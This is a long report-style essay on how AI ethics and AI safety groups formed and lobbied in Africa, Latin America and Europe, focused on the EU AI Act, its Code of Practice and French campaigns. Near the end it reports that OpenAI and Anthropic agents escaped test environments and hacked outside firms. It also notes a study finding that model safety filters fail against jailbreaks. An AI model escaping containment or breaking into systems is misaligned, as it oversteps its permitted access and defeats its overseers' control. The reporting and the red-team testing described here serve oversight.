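Ushahidi had already encountered a failure that the film *Coded Bias* described. For 17 years it had run software that collects public reports about elections, disasters and human-rights violations, and people had used it in more than 160 countries. Volunteers sorted and translated the reports by hand. When Lungati's team considered using AI for this work, they found that existing systems lacked many of the languages and much of the local context.

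On the podcast, Buolamwini talked about surveillance, the energy and water that data centres use, and the trauma of Kenyan content moderators. Lungati agreed, but above all she wanted Africans to build more AI themselves. She said they lacked trained people, computing power, data and suitable policy, and she praised a data licence that lets communities decide how others use their languages.

The contact continued after that evening. Lungati was due to join the Oxford programme as a fellow, and Ushahidi's *Data is Destiny* announces a working session beside the 2026 Skoll World Forum on how communities could share data without being exploited. The effect on the wider Kenyan audience is harder to judge, because the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Dr. Joy Buolamwini Concludes Global ‘Coded Bias’ World Tour* (2026) mentions a full house in Oxford but gives no attendance for Nairobi. It also counts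 seven cities on six continents, but the stops on the League's list and the final one in Boston are on four continents, or five if a planned Brazilian screening went ahead.

### Europe's pooled fund

Much of the American money for this work in Europe passes through the European AI & Society Fund, which collects contributions from foundations and awards grants to NGOs. It was set up in 2020 as the European AI Fund. According to its *Annual report 2025*, the Fund supported 60 organisations and 14 fellows in 27 countries that year, compared with 45 organisations in 19 countries in *Our impact in 2024*. Some of that growth may reflect a difference in counting, because the Fund also gives 27 as the number of countries it has reached in total since 2020.

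The fellows worked in eight teams on joint investigations into the market power of large American technology firms. Most of the organisations were already working on another cause before they took up AI. The organisations profiled by the European AI & Society Fund include Croatian trade unionists organising gig workers, a European council of autistic people, a sex workers' rights alliance, young Muslims tracking Islamophobia in language models, and Homo Digitalis, which challenges border surveillance in Greece. More than half of the 2025 grantees were social or environmental justice groups.

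That mix was deliberate. The European AI Fund's *How to fund public interest work around AI in Europe?* describes the Fund's early strategy as building policy skills and stronger connections between digital-rights and social-justice groups. The Fund's first main grant was meant to strengthen existing voices and bring in new ones. The report also urged the Fund to recruit funders from southern and eastern Europe.

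The Fund has had little success with that. The Network of European Foundations (NEF), which hosts it, names 18 funders in *State of Play* (2026). Only one, the Compagnia di San Paolo in Turin, is from southern Europe, and none is from eastern Europe. Seven are American: Ford, MacArthur, Hewlett, Mott, Mozilla, the Open Society Foundations and the AI Collaborative, which is part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic group. Luminate, which co-chairs the Fund with Germany's Stiftung Mercator, also grew out of Omidyar's giving. The remaining funders are from western Europe, including the Dutch Postcode Loterij and the Robert Bosch Foundation.

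Ford, MacArthur and Open Society were also among DAIR's first backers. So the ethics side, too, depends on a small group of donors, though a wider one than the safety camps and courses have, since those rely heavily on Open Philanthropy. The ethics side also receives less money. The European AI & Society Fund has awarded €13.6 million since 2020, according to its *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*. BlueDot alone has raised several times as much. The comparison is rough because the Fund is only one of several channels, but it gives some support to the critics' complaint about money.

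The European AI & Society Fund recently assessed 24 grantees for renewal and gave 14 of them a total of €1.8 million for two years. That is about €64,000 a year each, perhaps enough for one salary with overheads. A group that depends on such a grant has reason to notice what the Fund wants next, and the Fund has become more directive. Under its new five-year strategy, it wants to move from enabling others to being a "strategic actor". Its *Call for proposals* offers €2 million for changing how people talk about AI, on three topics the Fund chose: data centres, jobs and young people's lives. Applicants can still devise their own campaigns.

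### Paying workers to do the research

In Latin America, DAIR is linked to the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which people who label data and moderate content study their own workplaces. The sociologist Milagros Miceli had spent years interviewing such workers, including young people in the slums of Buenos Aires. Miceli says in *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry* that the research won awards but the workers' conditions stayed the same. Miceli began planning the project in mid-2023, and Gebru was the first to offer support. DAIR launched it in 2024 with the Weizenbaum Institute and the Technical University of Berlin.

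Kauffman, Wagner and colleagues explain in *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research* that the method adapts workers' inquiry from the Marxist tradition. Each worker chooses a question, a way of investigating it and a format, and the project pays them as researchers. Illustrators and translators help with production, and local lawyers check each piece before publication. The team later hired a trauma therapist because the research was forcing some people to relive what they had been through. In its first year the project published 16 pieces by workers from Kenya, Venezuela, Syria, Lebanon, Brazil and Germany.

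Oskarina Fuentes, who moved from Venezuela to Colombia and has worked on data platforms for more than ten years, made an animated film about irregular hours and unpaid time. Alexis Chávez reported that Amazon's Mechanical Turk pays some workers in gift cards, which makes them more dependent on the platform, especially where the economy is unstable. The Data Workers' Inquiry repository holds both pieces. INDL's *The Data Workers' Inquiry* (2024) lists Fuentes and Chávez as keynote panellists, alongside four of the Inquiry's organisers, at a conference on digital labour in Santiago in October 2024.

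Even here, someone has to do the translating Merry described. Miceli wanted the pieces to be readable abroad without losing their rawness, and writes that each suggested edit felt like "a small betrayal". The workers chose the questions, but academics in Berlin and at DAIR raised the money and decided how much to intervene.

Two other networks connect Latin American scholars and activists with colleagues elsewhere. Nick Couldry, Ulises Mejias and Paola Ricaurte founded Tierra Común, whose members study "data colonialism", the idea that companies take data from people's lives much as colonial powers took land. The A+ Alliance is a feminist coalition that tries to detect and correct gender bias in AI. Women at the Table, in Geneva, started it with Ciudadanía Inteligente, a Chilean group that already worked on democracy and technology. Ricaurte, who teaches in Mexico, also leads the Latin American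 hub of the Alliance's research network, and DAIR's Moorosi belongs to the Alliance.

### Which came first?

The best-known local groups are older than these networks, often by more than a decade, so the networks did not create them.

| Founded | Organisation | Base | Original business |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | European Digital Rights (EDRi) | Brussels | Federation of digital-rights groups |
| Early 2000s | Research ICT Africa | Cape Town | Research on telecoms and internet policy |
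| 2005 | Derechos Digitales | Santiago | Human rights online |
| 2008 | Centre for Internet and Society | Bengaluru | Research on internet policy and access |
| 2008 | Ushahidi | Nairobi | Mapping reports from the public |
| 2016 | Algorithmic Justice League | United States | Bias in AI |
| 2020 | European AI Fund | Brussels | Grants for NGOs working on AI |
| 2021 | DAIR | United States and elsewhere | Independent AI research |
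| 2024 | Data Workers' Inquiry | Berlin and elsewhere | Research by data workers |

The upper half of the table lists groups that survived and became well known, so it probably overstates how much existed before. Smaller and newer groups might owe more to outside help. Kenya provides a partial check, because its data workers organised only recently. Content moderators in Nairobi voted to form a union in 2023, before the Inquiry existed. When other workers decided to start a Data Labelers Association, they asked the Inquiry's team for support, and the team helped organise the launch. This account comes from Miceli, who has an obvious interest in crediting the workers, but the order of events fits the older cases.

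Older groups can be subject to foreign influence too. American foundations, including Omidyar's, were funding Ushahidi within a couple of years of its launch, and foreign donors had supported digital-rights work in many countries long before AI became a grant category. The newer AI networks mostly found organisations that already knew how to deal with foreign sponsors and could therefore bargain over the terms. A student who starts an AI safety group from someone else's syllabus has much less bargaining power.

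### The names they choose

Few of these groups call themselves "AI ethics" organisations. Tech Brew used that label for DAIR, but DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) calls the institute "independent" and "community-rooted". The European AI & Society Fund uses the term "public interest", and its *Shaping the AI debate* refers to a "tech justice movement". Derechos Digitales has digital rights in its name. The Kenyan moderators formed a union, the A+ Alliance calls its work feminist, and Tierra Común uses the language of decolonisation. "Ethics" appears most prominently in the name of the Oxford institute that sponsored Buolamwini's tour.

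Part of the reason may be that companies are too comfortable with terms like "ethics" and "responsible AI". Miceli recalls potential funders who nodded politely until they realised that the Inquiry was not a "responsible AI" project, since it invited workers to name the firms exploiting them. The word "safety", however, has become acceptable. The European AI & Society Fund's *Shaping AI to better serve society* describes the goal as AI that is "safe and fair for everyone".

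The networks do carry some of the critics' arguments abroad. At DAIR's launch, 16 months before the pause letter, Gebru said that people had elevated AI "to a superhuman level" and that it had to come back down to earth. More recently, the European Fund pointed out that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply while the company warned how dangerous its own model was. But both were criticizing the technology industry. A Greek group can take the Fund's money to fight border surveillance without having an opinion about alignment researchers.

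### Encode, which fits neither camp

Unlike most ethics networks, Encode has national chapters, and its work has spanned both AI ethics and AI safety. Sneha Revanur founded it as Encode Justice in 2020, when she was a teenager in California, and it had dropped "Justice" from its name by early 2025. Its first campaign opposed a ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk scores, a classic concern of the ethics community. A year after its joint letter with the Future of Life Institute, it co-sponsored the vetoed California bill.

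Its chapters abroad continued both parts of that history. Before the Paris summit of February 2025, 11 members from India, Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya, Bangladesh, Saudi Arabia, Lebanon, Uzbekistan and the United States published a joint report, *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide* (Podar, Baffour and colleagues). They wanted richer countries to help the global South set up AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that test advanced systems. They also wanted a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons, responsible use of AI for development, human-rights assessments before deployment, and less linguistic and cultural bias.

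None of the five is about losing control of advanced AI. The institutes that Podar and colleagues describe would protect countries from unregulated deployments, misuse of data and biased algorithms. They would also audit development projects, where "safety" might mean checking that a medical system trained on European patients works for African ones. This is a clear case of adaptation, because the institution and its name come from the safety community, while much of its planned work comes from the ethics community. The report cites research on frontier AI regulation and on facial recognition's errors with darker skin, and it warns against "safety-washing", companies' use of safety talk as cover.

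Podar and colleagues also suggested that some Southern governments were missing from the earlier safety summits because they had not been invited, lacked the staff to contribute, or saw little on the agenda that concerned them. Yet their recommendations are addressed to the North and leave what Southern governments should do to a later report. They ask Northern safety institutes to work with Southern institutions to write "localised adaptation blueprints" of the Northern institutes' protocols, so the South would still be adapting Northern protocols.

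## Did Brussels inherit the split?

Brussels had a well-organised digital-rights movement long before anyone opened an AI safety office there. Both communities then lobbied on the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and which came into force in August 2024. Drafters of bills in Latin America later borrowed from the Act, so the lobbying mattered beyond Europe.

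In *Between Fundamental Rights and Existential Risks*, Lisa Sophie Fenner studied NGOs' policy and campaign documents on the Act. She found a split between traditional digital-rights groups, which treated fundamental rights as the most pressing issue, and newer groups working only on AI, which wanted the law to reduce existential risk. She attributes the difference to institutional, organisational and financial factors.

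Law, organisational history and funding could each help explain the split. Privacy and non-discrimination are rights under EU law, enforced by courts and regulators, so a rights group can tell legislators that existing law already binds them. EU law has nothing comparable on human extinction. Members of European Digital Rights (EDRi) had fought surveillance for years and could treat the AI Act as a continuation of that work, whereas the Future of Life Institute had worked on existential risk since its foundation in 2014. The institute's backers have included Elon Musk, Skype's Jaan Tallinn and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Vitalik Buterin, while many European rights groups rely on foundations such as those behind the European AI & Society Fund.

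In a later version, Fenner (2026) compares two very active organisations and describes the newer groups as based in the United States. NGOs have little room to influence EU law, so she thinks one side's idea of risk is likely to win. But two organisations chosen to illustrate a divide will look divided, and comparing them cannot show how many groups hold views in between. The two sides' demands and the letters they signed give a fuller picture.

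### Two campaigns for one law

The Commission's draft sorted uses of AI by risk. It banned a few, put duties on "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, and left most others alone. The rights groups worked within that scheme and tried to extend it. On 30 November 2021, 115 organisations published a joint statement. According to epicenter.works (2021), one of the drafters, it was written by EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, the European Disability Forum and six other groups. A copy from Amnesty International (2021) gives the number of organisations behind the statement as 114.

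The signatories wrote that AI worsens existing imbalances of power and that the harm often falls on the most marginalised people. Gebru launched DAIR two days later, so they did not get this argument from DAIR, though American research such as *Gender Shades* had been circulating for years. They had nine goals, among them a longer list of bans, new duties for organisations that use high-risk systems, and a way to add new uses to every risk category, including the bans. Access Now set out these demands in *The EU Needs An Artificial Intelligence Act That Protects Fundamental Rights*, published by Scoop.

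By the final negotiations in 2023, the coalition had grown to 150 groups. ECNL's *150 human rights organisations call on EU institutions to protect people’s rights* calls for a full ban on remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, in public places, whether police use it live or on recorded footage. The groups also opposed a blanket exemption for national security. Avaaz and its allies asked negotiators to keep compulsory fundamental rights impact assessments for all high-risk uses, public and private. Organisations carry out these assessments before using a system, to work out whom it could harm and what to do about it.

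The coalition won part of what it wanted. The final Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public except in listed cases, but it allows searches of recorded footage under certain conditions and exempts national security. Impact assessments survived, but only public authorities and some private companies have to do them. High-risk systems must meet accessibility requirements, which AlgorithmWatch (2024) counted as a demand fulfilled. The coalition was unimpressed overall. Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024) and ECNL's *Packed with loopholes* (2024) both criticise the Act in their titles.

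The Future of Life Institute opened its Brussels office in mid-2021 with a team of three, according to NEWS.am's summary of a 2022 POLITICO report. It mainly wanted the law to cover general-purpose models, which might be used both to write essays and to screen job applicants. The Commission's draft regulated particular uses, so it had no clear place for such models. The institute also wanted a broader ban on AI that manipulates people, because the draft mentioned only "subliminal" methods.

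Mark Brakel, the former diplomat who ran the institute's European policy work, talked about present harms as well as extinction. His examples of "AI safety failures today" were plane crashes caused by an autopilot that nobody could overrule and the storming of the US Capitol, which he blamed on algorithms that maximise engagement. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a centre-right member of the European Parliament (MEP), found the institute's staff pragmatic and technically competent, if sometimes "a bit too worried about technology". Before the pause letter made the argument famous, POLITICO also found people in Brussels who feared that talk of unlikely threats would distract from more pressing issues.

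The institute got most of what it wanted. The Act's final ban on manipulation covers more than subliminal methods, and *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes a parallel governance track for general-purpose models. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", need extra evaluation and risk assessment.

It is hard to say how much the institute contributed to this. ChatGPT appeared in the middle of the negotiations and would probably have forced legislators to deal with general-purpose models anyway. Many critics of existential-risk talk wanted the same rules. *Views on AI aren't binary* cites a brief in which the AI Now Institute argued that general-purpose AI "should not be excluded" from the Act. Avaaz and its allies told negotiators that voluntary codes were not enough for these models.

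In late 2023, two AI start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, pressed the French and German governments to oppose regulating such models. Corporate Europe Observatory, a lobbying watchdog that often signs letters with rights groups, attacked the companies' campaign in *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023). The Future of Life Institute also fought corporate lobbying, in *Save the EU AI Act*. The two sides were defending the same part of the law but campaigned separately.

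### Four compulsory risks

The Act gives little detail on which systemic risks a company must look for and leaves much of that to a voluntary Code of Practice. Regulators presume that companies following the Code comply with the law. Thirteen independent experts wrote it between 2024 and 2025 with input from more than 1,000 participants, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). One of the co-chairs was Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement.

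The third draft, in March 2025, caused the most trouble. In *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (2025), Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris set out what had changed. Companies had to assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- cyber offence
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation

Discrimination had been on the compulsory list in earlier drafts. It was now optional, along with risks to privacy, freedom of expression, democratic processes, the environment and financial stability, and the risk that models produce child sexual abuse material.

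This mattered because, for each of the four risks on the compulsory list, a company had to define levels of severity, including one it would consider unacceptable. It also had to bring in outside assessors, but they needed to examine only the risks the company had identified. A company could therefore leave discrimination off its own list without anyone having to check whether that was a mistake.

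The drafters had three main reasons. They argued that a systemic risk must arise from "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, whereas much weaker models can also discriminate. They thought other laws dealt better with rights. They also wanted to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many AI companies already used.

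The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) is the most detailed reply. Its main points were these:

- **Scale.** Systemic risk also depends on a model's reach, because thousands of products may inherit its flaws.
- **Capability.** Some discrimination does grow with capability. In one study, larger models understood African-American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers.
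- **Other laws.** The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Act's duties on high-risk systems fall mostly on whoever builds or uses the system, who may be unable to fix a flaw in someone else's model.

The last point seems to me the hardest to answer.

The legal argument is more evenly balanced, because the Act's definition of systemic risk gives each side some support. It requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, but it also lists fundamental rights among the things that could be harmed.

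Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the Act for the European Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who led them for the member states under Spain's presidency, objected too. Benifei and Artigas (2025) wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, urging her to reject any Code that did not reflect the Act's principles. Benifei told Fortune (2025) that the political climate might have contributed to the weaker draft. The month before, US Vice President JD Vance had warned European governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies.

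NGOs from both sides then signed a joint protest, the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). The rights organisations included ARTICLE 19, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the children's rights group 5Rights. The Future Society and Pour Demain, two think tanks that work largely on risks from advanced AI, also signed, but the Future of Life Institute did not. To support their case, the signatories quoted the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by Bengio, which lists biased outputs and sexual abuse images among the well-established harms of general-purpose AI.

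The third draft was not a clear victory for one camp. Its four compulsory risks look like a safety researcher's list, but the optional list also included risks to non-human welfare, a favourite cause of many effective altruists. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues blamed corporate pressure, not rival NGOs, though they used the language of the quarrel when they contrasted rights violations happening today with "theoretical or long-term existential risks".

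The final Code, published on 10 July 2025, was a compromise. Companies must always assess the same four risks, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that they must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Rights groups therefore won a requirement that companies look for such risks, but no fixed list of them. Bruna Martins dos Santos of WITNESS, a human-rights group, called the Code more balanced than earlier drafts but thought it still put companies' interests ahead of civil society's requests.

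Two weeks before publication, a coalition of more than 40 academics and organisations had asked the Commission not to give in to industry. The coalition included Geoffrey Hinton, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the safety researcher Stuart Russell. It wanted compulsory third-party testing and a safety unit of 100 staff, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code as Nobel Laureates Warn*. CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice* reports that the whole coalition also criticised the optional rights assessments. The Center for AI and Digital Policy presents that criticism as its own, and its account is probably more reliable because it took part in the coalition.

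### A fellowship for future regulators

A law like this needs people who can enforce it, and the safety community had started training them early. The Talos Fellowship began as the EU Tech Policy Fellowship, run by Training for Good, which Cillian Crosson founded in 2021 through an EA charity incubator. Conrad's *Talos Network needs your support in 2025* describes the fellowship's three stages. Fellows study EU AI policy for eight weeks, then spend seven days in Brussels meeting officials and think-tank staff. Some then take a paid placement of four to six months, which often becomes a permanent job.

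Talos Network reports that 58 of its 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025, or 70 per cent, moved into roles that contribute directly to advanced-AI policy and safety. Some went to the EU's AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Others went to the British government's AI safety institute, the OECD and think tanks.

Selection probably inflates that figure, as it does ML4Good's. The category is also broad, since it includes jobs at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank that covers most areas of EU policy. One reader of Talos's fundraising appeal asked whether its fellows do more to reduce existential risk than the people employers would otherwise have hired. Talos had not listed that question among its uncertainties.

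Talos projected a budget of €2.5 million for 2026 and trains about 50 people a year. That is roughly €50,000 per fellow, more than 30 times the cost of a place at an ML4Good camp, though the budget also pays for placements and a new programme for senior professionals. The total budget is about as much as the European AI & Society Fund has awarded across Europe in an average year.

Most of the money has come from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Talos found this awkward because some government bodies and think tanks hesitate to accept staff paid entirely by one American donor. It therefore sought €200,000 from other donors, mainly to pay for placements in government.

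Talos places people with organisations from both camps. Its listed hosts include the Future of Life Institute, The Future Society and Pour Demain, as well as the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. A foundation close to effective altruism has therefore helped pay for junior staff at organisations that fought to keep discrimination covered by the Code. The Center for Democracy & Technology is based in Washington, so Fenner's contrast between traditional rights groups and newer US-based ones does not fit every case.

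### Who works in the safety unit?

In March 2026, MLex, a news service for lawyers and lobbyists, published the comment piece *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Bertuzzi wrote that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit had links to effective altruism, and that a catastrophe-focused agenda was gaining influence there. He contrasted this agenda with an AI ethics tradition centred on human rights.

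"Links" is a broad term that covers any former Talos fellow, whatever their beliefs about extinction. The officials do not seem to have replied in public. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Virkkunen later told the European Parliament that the unit had more than 40 staff, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. She was answering a question about technical capacity, not responding to Bertuzzi. Her answer does not contradict Bertuzzi, since a cybersecurity specialist can also be an effective altruist.

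The Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy, to head the unit after the post had been vacant for about 18 months, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank that also hosts Talos fellows, had pressed for top scientific talent instead of "familiar faces". Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributes the office's hiring problems to low pay, slow procedures and pressure to represent all member states. Even if no one planned it, an office that pays badly and needs people who understand loss of control will tend to attract those who find the subject urgent, and many of them will have encountered effective altruism.

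The Commission also sought outside expertise. According to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026), in late 2025 it awarded contracts to EquiStamp, Epoch AI and METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests advanced models, for work related to loss of control. A Scientific Panel of 60 experts advises the AI Office on general-purpose models. CAIS (2026), the American organisation behind the extinction statement, announced that one of its researchers had joined the panel. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped to build Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës, who has led The Future Society, is vice-chair.

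Rights groups sit mainly on a different body, the Advisory Forum. Only 36 of its 174 members are non-profits, and the Commission took nine months after applications closed to choose them, according to ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum*. The Forum started work in June 2026, too late to advise on several important guidelines. Its members elected Laura Lazaro Cabrera, of the Center for Democracy & Technology's European office, as one of two co-chairs.

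Bertuzzi has a point about who is closest to the enforcers. His worry that their beliefs could shape enforcement is harder to assess, because the Code required companies to assess the risk of loss of control five months before the safety unit had a head. Officials can still choose how hard to press companies on the open-ended category that includes fundamental rights.

### Deregulation and escaped agents

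A common threat might have brought the two sides together. On 3 July 2025, the heads of 46 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A week later, Caroli and Uuk (2025) defended the rules for general-purpose models. Laura Caroli had worked on the Act as Benifei's adviser and had co-written the March article with Lazaro Cabrera, and Risto Uuk was at the Future of Life Institute. The day before their article appeared, 43 organisations had signed EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). Almost all were rights, consumer or transparency groups, but The Future Society signed too.

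The Commission went ahead with a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus. In spring 2026, 40 groups signed Amnesty International's *Open Letter* asking legislators to reject it. They objected to weaker registration rules for high-risk systems, reduced powers for the bodies that protect fundamental rights, and changes affecting medical AI. This time, no prominent safety organisation signed, perhaps because none of these objections concerned the chapter on general-purpose models.

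| Date | Purpose of the letter | Rights groups | The Future Society | Pour Demain | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Keep rights risks compulsory in the Code | Signed | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| July 2025 | Stop any delay to the Act | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Spring 2026 | Reject the AI Omnibus | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign | Did not sign |
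| November 2026 | Fully enforce the rules for advanced models | None among the named leaders | Signed | Signed | Not among the named leaders |

A signature can be missing for many reasons besides hostility, including a missed email. Still, the pattern fits the way the Omnibus divided the law. Organisations using high-risk systems will not have to carry out rights impact assessments until 2 December 2027, 16 months later than first planned (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). By contrast, the Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2026. Fenner expected one idea of risk to win, which looks more plausible after the Omnibus than it did when the Act passed, although companies and governments caused the delay, not the safety groups.

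The incidents of 2026 then drew attention to the part of the law that had survived. In July, OpenAI agents escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axel Voss, a German MEP, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear whether the Commission could act. By October the AI Office was looking into both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had also hacked other firms, while lawyers disputed the law's scope, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

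In November, The Future Society, Pour Demain and the French safety group CeSIA led a letter with Russell and two MEPs. They wanted the Commission to check companies' claims independently and be ready to use all its powers, including fines and removing models from the market. Bengio, Russell and several MEPs had signed a similar appeal, which CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia, publicised. Safety organisations and their scientific allies were the most visible advocates in both cases.

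Relations remained unfriendly in some places. In November 2025, more than 70 scientists asked Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to retract her statement that AI would approach human reasoning the following year. They accused her of promoting "AI hype", a charge also made in the reply to the pause letter. A fellow of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties spoke for them in RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. CEPS's *Europe needs a more strategic approach for tackling AI risks* (2026), published after the summer's hacks, describes the debate over AI risks as increasingly divisive.

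The two communities were also in contact. Benifei, who had fought for rights in the Code, joined Uuk at an event on catastrophic risk where speakers also discussed inequality and lost jobs, according to PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*. The labels were mixing too. In November 2026, the Commission's ethics advisers subtitled *The next phase of artificial intelligence* "governing for safety, security and human agency".

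The Advisory Forum met in Brussels the same month. AI Office staff briefed members on recent incidents, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Moës came to discuss how the Scientific Panel and the Forum could work together. Members then considered whether to make AI companions or AI agents one of the Forum's subjects. If they choose agents, rights groups will have a formal say on a problem that Brussels has so far left mostly to safety specialists.

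## What became of the two camps in France, Germany and elsewhere in Europe?

In Brussels, safety groups and rights groups both fought over the text of the AI Act. They had no similar shared focus in national politics, and the two communities often developed with little contact. In France, safety campaigners and critics of AI protested separately against the Paris summit of February 2025. In Germany, a rights group published a detailed attack on longtermism, much of it aimed at Americans and Britons.

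### From student camps to a national centre

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) grew out of the student recruiting that had produced the ML4Good camps. It opened in March 2024 and had eight employees by the end of that year, when it introduced itself on LessWrong. It still taught students, through accredited courses at ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay, two of the country's most selective institutions, and it posted its lectures on YouTube in French. But it had also moved into research, policy and publicity.

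CeSIA's main research project tested the filters that companies put around a model to catch dangerous requests. Every filter did badly on at least one set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's rules. CeSIA also worked with LNE, the national testing laboratory that was preparing to evaluate AI for the French state, and contributed to the EU's Code of Practice. With Yoshua Bengio's support, it published an opinion article calling for "red lines" that AI development must not cross.

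To reach the general public, CeSIA advised or gave interviews to nine French YouTubers. One of the resulting videos passed three million views in a month, which CeSIA equates to almost a tenth of the French people who use YouTube. That estimate is generous, since one person can watch twice and some viewers live in Belgium or Quebec. In a departure from the Cambridge syllabus, CeSIA's staff prefer to explain the risks through failures that someone has already demonstrated, and they avoid abstractions such as the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal.

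### What 62 per cent of the French chose

CeSIA also commissioned a survey from the polling firm OpinionWay and published the results in spring 2026, shortly before G7 ministers met in Paris. According to CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA*, only 8 per cent of respondents wanted to speed up AI development in France and Europe, while 42 per cent wanted to slow it sharply or pause it temporarily. Asked what should guide AI above all, 62 per cent chose "safety, rights and ethics" ("la sécurité, les droits et l'éthique") and 21 per cent chose "performance and innovation".

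The first answer combines the vocabularies of both camps, so someone who worried only about facial recognition would pick it, and so would someone who worried only about extinction. The word "sécurité" is also ambiguous. CeSIA notes that it is the usual translation of "safety", but French politicians also use it for policing and public order. The 62 per cent therefore cannot be read as support for AI safety as the field uses the term.

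CeSIA presents the survey as evidence that everyone opposes accelerating AI development. That claim is too strong, because half of the respondents chose neither acceleration nor a sharp slowdown or pause. *La faisabilité d'une pause*, by the protest group Pause IA, goes further and cites surveys in which nearly 70 per cent of the public backed a pause. CeSIA's figure for a sharp slowdown or pause is much lower, even though it includes people who only want to slow down. People are probably less likely to choose a pause when offered several speeds than when asked only to accept or reject one.

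The survey is better evidence of CeSIA's concerns than of French public opinion. Some questions covered dangers that concern the safety community, and 78 per cent of respondents worried about AI helping to design chemical or biological weapons and 75 per cent about losing control of some systems. Elsewhere the survey combined the safety and ethics agendas. Nearly eight in ten respondents supported international agreements to ban uses and capabilities that threaten "human life or fundamental rights". In its commentary, CeSIA also complained about deepfakes, scams and the delay to the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, an issue its counterparts in Brussels had mostly not taken up.

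Other French organisations have also used the words "safe" and "ethical" together. The think tank Renaissance Numérique (2025), which had worked on civil society's role in AI governance and on public education, joined the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

### Separate protests against one summit

Pause IA is the French branch of PauseAI, a movement that wants an international treaty to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. Maxime Fournes, who had worked in deep learning for about ten years, spent two years building up the French branch without pay, as da Rui and Fournes recount in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. He now runs PauseAI worldwide.

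Pause IA's *Presentation Document* describes a day of talks planned for the weekend before the Paris summit, with more than 200 participants and at least ten partner organisations. The group invited civil-society organisations to run stands, lead debates and help write the programme.

Much of French civil society was involved in other efforts. La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights group, had brought together more than twenty organisations in a coalition called Hiatus. The first signatories of Hiatus's *AI against human, social and environmental rights* (2025) included the Human Rights League (LDH), the Solidaires trade unions, a teachers' union, the anti-globalisation group Attac, and L'Atelier Paysan, which works with farmers. Le Monde published the same text on 6 February as *L'intelligence artificielle accélère le désastre écologique, renforce les injustices* (2025).

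The full manifesto, in La Quadrature du Net's *Launch of the Hiatus Coalition, to Resist AI and its World*, makes many of the same complaints as the American critics, about exploited workers in the global South, discrimination by gender, class and race, and power concentrated in a few companies. Other complaints, such as austerity in public services and the deskilling of farmers and artists, come from French politics. Hiatus also rejects the idea that AI must bring progress "provided certain risks are taken into account". By that reasoning, neither bias audits nor safety tests would be enough. The coalition wants democratic control of the technology and drastic limits on its use.

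At least four groups planned protests or counter-events around the summit.

| February 2025 | Organiser | Action | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Hiatus | Manifesto in the national press | Ecological damage, injustice and concentrated power |
| 7 | A student "anti-industrial" assembly | Blockade of a university building | Courses that celebrate technological development |
| 10 | Pause IA's supporters | Call for a street demonstration | The race to build more powerful AI |
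| 10 | Philosopher Éric Sadin and the journalists' union SNJ | Counter-summit in a theatre | Effects on work and human life |

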